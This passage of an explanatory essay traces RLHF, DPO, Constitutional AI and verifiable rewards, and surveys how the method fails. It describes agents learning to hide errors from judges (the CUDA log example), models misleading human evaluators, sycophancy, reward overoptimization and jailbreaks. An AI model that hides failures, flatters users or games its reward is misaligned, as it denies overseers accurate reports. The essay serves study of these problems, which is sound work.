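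Every term is now a probability that the two language models can compute. Training adjusts π so that the formula predicts people's choices, using the same kind of loss that was previously used to train the reward model. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved the probability of the other. The difference is then ln 4, and the formula predicts an 80 percent chance that a person would choose the preferred answer.

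The 2023 paper reports that DPO did as well as or better than methods based on PPO, with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well the resulting models handle unfamiliar prompts compared with models trained on an explicit reward. They may do worse, because DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of pairs, and the 2017 agents did badly when all their feedback came at the start. But a language model starts out far more competent than those agents, and developers can collect new pairs and run DPO again.

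### Replacing the human judge

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept the reward model but relied less on human judgments. Its developers wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. A model first answered harmful requests, used a principle to criticise and rewrite its answers, and was then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model used a principle to choose the better of two answers. These choices replaced human comparisons about harm, while people still judged helpfulness.

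The developers wanted to test whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, a small step towards the assistants in the 2018 agenda. They also wanted an assistant that would explain its objections, since their earlier one had tended to evade difficult questions, and they wanted to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changed. A written list of principles is also easier for outsiders to inspect than tens of thousands of individual choices. But the AI judge's interpretation of a principle now determines what the assistant learns, so people need to check that too.

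When an answer is easy to check, developers don't need a judge of either kind. A program can compare a solution to a maths problem with the known answer or run tests on a piece of code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training models by imitation, then with DPO, then with RL on such rewards. For the largest model, the team replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. PPO needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect, and developers often build it from a reward model. GRPO doesn't use that network, so the team no longer needed a reward model.

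The institute's next models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), follow the same sequence, and their data is public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses that data, lists 2.1 million examples for imitation and 150,000 preference pairs for DPO, covering chat, precise instructions, code and science. The preference stage uses delta learning, which pairs a strong model's answer with a weaker model's answer to the same prompt and treats the stronger model's as preferred. The model still learns from compared pairs, as in 2017, but no person has to judge them. Other researchers use the recipe as a standard base. For example, *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through all three stages, with groups of eight answers in the last.

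Olmo 3 shows that developers can build a capable assistant without new human comparisons, but it is unclear whether they have stopped using them, because the companies behind the leading closed models publish far less about their data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2026 monograph by Chen, Chi and colleagues, still names RLHF alongside verifiable rewards as methods that have proved highly effective for language models. Verifiable rewards are hand-written reward functions, and they work for maths and code, as they did for chess, because a program can check the result. There is still no such test for a good conversation, the example Amodei gave in 2017.

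### Did the research help safety?

In 2017 Amodei had guessed that safety work sped up AI progress only a little, but ChatGPT's success reopened the question. In January 2023 Christiano defended his part in developing RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He argued that the simplest plausible approach to alignment is to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge how much they would like the consequences of a system's actions, and to train the system to act accordingly. He expected simple versions to fail, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. But he thought researchers could hardly study those failures, or the more ambitious methods meant to fix them, until the basic method worked. He did not claim that better RLHF automatically means better alignment.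 He added that much of the older alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF already solves, unless RLHF needs impractical amounts of human feedback.

The main criticism of the work is that it hastened dangerous systems by making AI profitable. Christiano answered that RLHF mattered little to revenue at that point, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. One commenter on the post found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which they estimated was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that people had been underestimating language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

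Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared assumptions. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 percent to that. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money went more directly towards such systems and guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Neither guess was based on measurements, and both are for ChatGPT as a whole.

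They still disagreed about whether imitating good conversations would have produced much the same product. The critic pointed to Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically in public in early 2023. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. A commenter in another thread explained that OpenAI had trained the earlier one to imitate answers that people had rated highly and the later one with PPO and a reward model. Human judgments went into both, so the comparison tests the RL stage more than the value of those judgments. InstructGPT offers better evidence, which favours the critic. About 73 percent of the time, contractors preferred the final model to one trained only on demonstrations. But the final model had also learned from much more human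 data, and nobody had tested what the same effort spent on demonstrations would have achieved.

Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims, arguing that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

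He also argued that holding RLHF back would at best have created an "overhang", in which people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would then have been more sudden. One reader replied that it would be better still if everyone then chose not to rush, and that more advanced AI helps reckless people as well as careful ones. Christiano's argument is strongest if nobody could have coordinated a choice not to rush.

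A different objection holds that RLHF makes models less safe than plain text prediction. On this view, a model that predicts text keeps to the kinds of things people actually write and can be made useful with clever prompting, whereas RL pushes it towards whatever scores well. The pseudonymous writer Janus had described how tuned models lose variety in their answers. Christiano agreed that they do and called it intentional. He thought that almost all the differences his critics described already appeared when a model learned to imitate demonstrations, and he saw no reason why predicting human demonstrators should be less safe than predicting the internet. He took seriously a different danger, that a system selected for high reward might disempower people to get it.

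He had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size. He found this the most compelling argument against his own work, because researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime. If safety researchers had done harm, he thought the stronger argument was that they did so by helping to train large language models at all.

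## Where the method fails: the judges, the reward model and the training

Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to fail because people cannot always judge the consequences of what a system does. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, surveyed this problem and many others, and sorted them by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also separated faults that better practice could fix from fundamental ones, which no form of RLHF could overcome, though they concede that the boundary is soft. Careless judging is fixable, because developers can train judges and check their work, but the limits of human judgment on hard tasks are fundamental. In one study the survey cites, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited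 time.

The 2023 survey "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" mainly recommends using RLHF as one of several safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way, such as outside audits, tests with hostile inputs and research into how models work internally. It also calls for companies to disclose how they choose and train judges, handle disagreements among them and test the reward model.

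### Judges who cannot see everything

The people who judged the robot hand could not see depth. When an assistant browses the web or runs commands on a computer, much more is hidden from the user, who often sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches in such cases. In its model, the agent sees everything, but the judge sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever run seems better. Ordinary RLHF treats these preferences as if the judge had seen everything, so the agent learns to make its work look good.

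In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Emmons, one of the authors, explained to Filan the two ways this goes wrong. As a child told to clean the house, he could sweep dirt under the couch so that the house looked cleaner than it was. The paper calls this deceptive inflation. Or he could carry his broom through the living room on every trip, so that his parents saw him working while they tried to watch television. This is overjustification, which gives the parents a more accurate picture but makes them worse off.

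The formal definitions compare a policy with the truly best one. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average value as the judge estimates it. E⁺ is the average amount by which the judge overestimates the policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underestimates them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the truly best policy.
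- **Overjustification:** E⁻ and J are both lower than for the truly best policy.

The main theorem compares the truly best policy with a worse one that is optimal under RLHF. If the best policy is not also optimal under RLHF, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation, because the RLHF policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both. The proof assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the judge.

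The paper's example is an agent that has installed a graphics driver and can go on to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The judge reads only a log. A successful installation prints a message and a failed one prints an error, but the agent can suppress errors. A hidden failure then leaves the same log as not trying. Stopping after the driver adds nothing to the score, a visible failure costs 5 points, and a hidden one costs 5 + r, where r is the extra penalty for hiding it. If the log is silent about CUDA, the judge thinks there is a probability p that the agent hid a failure, and so values the silence at −p(5 + r). Suppressing errors pays if this is better than −5, which means

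p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, a judge scores a silent log lower than an honest error message only when they think a hidden failure is more than 83 percent likely. A judge who thinks it is 50 percent likely gives the silent log −3 and the error message −5. The agent therefore learns to hide failures, even though a hidden failure is really worth −6.

A more suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. If p is 90 percent, silence scores −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure. If the installation will probably fail, the agent should stop after the driver. But stopping looks to this judge like hiding something, so the agent tries anyway and lets the judge see the error. Emmons agreed with Filan that overjustification is partly a downside of people's caution.

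If developers knew what the judge believed, they could sometimes correct for it. Suppose a judge sees that the agent tried to install a program but not whether it worked, and assumes a 10 percent chance of failure. The judge's rating is 90 percent of the value of success plus 10 percent of the value of failure. Given ratings of enough cases with different odds, an algorithm can solve for the two values, as with simultaneous equations. But if two outcomes always appear in the same proportions, more feedback cannot separate their values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's ratings cannot show which of the two the judge would prefer.

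Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four toy cases, with a program as the judge. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers consider one of those successes luck. These experiments test the mathematics but do not measure how often language models behave this way. Emmons told Filan that the group had run no experiments on how deeply such habits would take hold in a model.

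The theory's other assumptions favor RLHF, since they include unlimited comparisons and judges whose errors follow a known formula exactly. Emmons also thinks the trade-off applies beyond RLHF, to any process that selects for how good things look to people, and the paper extends the argument to DPO. Since nobody knows exactly what real judges believe, the more practical remedy is to give them better tools for inspecting what an agent did, which costs money and takes judging time.

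### Answers that only sound right

People can also see a whole answer and misjudge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this more common. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong outputs that they accepted rose in all three experiments:

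| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the judges wrote.

This evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They call their counter-evidence partial but think the bugs are enough to threaten the conclusions. The 2024 percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads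 people.

One remedy, proposed in recursive reward modeling, is to give judges an AI assistant that looks for errors. But in three experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10, 22 and 46 percent of the time.

### Judges who like agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Sharma and colleagues linked it to human preferences in a 2023 study, which *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises. In comparisons collected by Anthropic, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training using models of these preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable and less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

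RLHF is not the only possible cause of sycophancy. Casper and colleagues note that models trained only to predict text are sycophantic too, and say it is unclear how much RLHF adds. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their answers in 4 to 11 percent of cases when asked "Are you sure?", a question that contains no new information. The researchers attribute this to RLHF, but they could not examine the models' internals, so the question of how much RLHF adds remains open. Developers can reduce sycophancy by choosing judges who reward accuracy and instructing them to do so, but this works only where the judges can tell what is accurate.

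### Judges who disagree

Casper and colleagues report that judges in the InstructGPT project and two similar ones agreed with each other or with the researchers 63 to 77 percent of the time, where random choices would give 50 percent. About half of InstructGPT's judges were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreement with its own researchers, so the measured disagreement may understate how much people in general differ.

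A single reward model treats disagreement among judges as random error. Suppose 60 percent of judges find an allergy warning in a recipe slightly annoying and always choose the version without it. The other 40 percent have allergies and always choose the version with it. The Bradley-Terry model fits this split by scoring the version without the warning ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. It would learn the same gap if every judge were nearly indifferent and chose the version without the warning 60 percent of the time.

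RL then turns a 60 percent majority into a near-certainty. If the starting model includes the warning half the time and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the training objective leaves it out 98 percent of the time. But if leaving it out is worth 1 point to each person in the majority and including it is worth 10 to each person in the minority, including it does more good, averaging 4 points per person compared with 0.6. Casper and colleagues use similar numbers to show that comparisons can favour the worse option because they do not record how much people care.

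Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed this kind of problem in 2023, where the algorithm lacks relevant information such as who gave each answer. Developers can make the disagreement visible by recording who the judges are and modelling groups separately. But they still have to decide whose preferences prevail when groups want incompatible things, which Casper and colleagues compare to the choices democracies make by voting.

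Some disagreement may not reflect settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form an opinion on the spot when asked. When they removed the most inconsistent judges from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The choice of judges therefore matters, but the remaining judges are not necessarily right, and removing people for inconsistency may remove some groups more than others.

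*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that an even split can also mean that a difference is hard to see. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst, but A's advantages take effort to notice. Judges prefer A to B 52 percent of the time, A to C 55 percent, and B to C 73 percent. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair appears 100 times, B wins 121 comparisons and A only 107, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. Collecting more judgments of the same kind would not correct this, but giving judges more time or help with the difficult pairs could.

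Xing found circular patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. No single set of scores can represent such patterns. Uneven attention would produce them, but so could groups of users with different tastes.

The judges' working conditions also affect the data. According to Casper and colleagues, companies often pay them per example, which rewards haste, and more and more people who do this kind of work pass it to chatbots. They also write that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for mentally and emotionally demanding work, a figure from a 2023 report by the journalist Billy Perrigo about people who labelled descriptions of violence and abuse to train a filter. Preference judges compare a model's answers instead, so the figure does not show what they earn. Casper and colleagues argue that companies should not choose people for RLHF work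 simply because they are available or cheap.

### The reward model under pressure

Even with perfect judges, the reward model only approximates their preferences. If training optimises too strongly for the model's predicted score, that score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised answers against a small model and scored the results with the gold one.

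They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training of the policy. The other way was RL with PPO. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the improvement in the gold score. The results fitted these curves:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d(a − b·d)
- **RL:** R = d(a − b·ln d)

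The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-n would reach its highest quality at d = 2.5 and return to its starting quality at d = 5. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

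Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. With RL, the coefficient *a* stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while *b* shrank. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

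The KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. Collecting new comparisons during training looks more promising. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·ln k to the final score. This agrees with the 2017 finding that an agent could get stuck in endless Pong rallies when all the feedback came at the start.

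Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits the results of these methods when GPT-4 judges the answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to the picture. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

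√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of ln M and K sets the limit, where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Developers should therefore let a model move further only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 percent. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

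All three studies use a model in place of people, so they measure how far a policy can exploit the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation.

### When the rewards are right

A policy can go wrong even if every reward in training is correct. If two goals always coincide during training, the policy may learn the wrong one and pursue it competently when the two later differ. Casper and colleagues consider this problem fundamental, because real use can always differ from training. They class weakness against "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions, as fixable. Developers can search for such prompts and train against them, but RLHF mainly improves average behaviour and guarantees nothing about the worst case.

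The loss of variety that Janus described in tuned models can be good or bad, depending on the task. If an assistant is 90 percent sure that the answer to a question is yes, it should always say "probably", rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" once. But when a user asks for stories about different people, variety makes the answers better.

The changes that RLHF makes can also be easy to undo. Emmons told Filan about research from Princeton in which about 12 cents' worth of further training through OpenAI's interface compromised a model's safety training.
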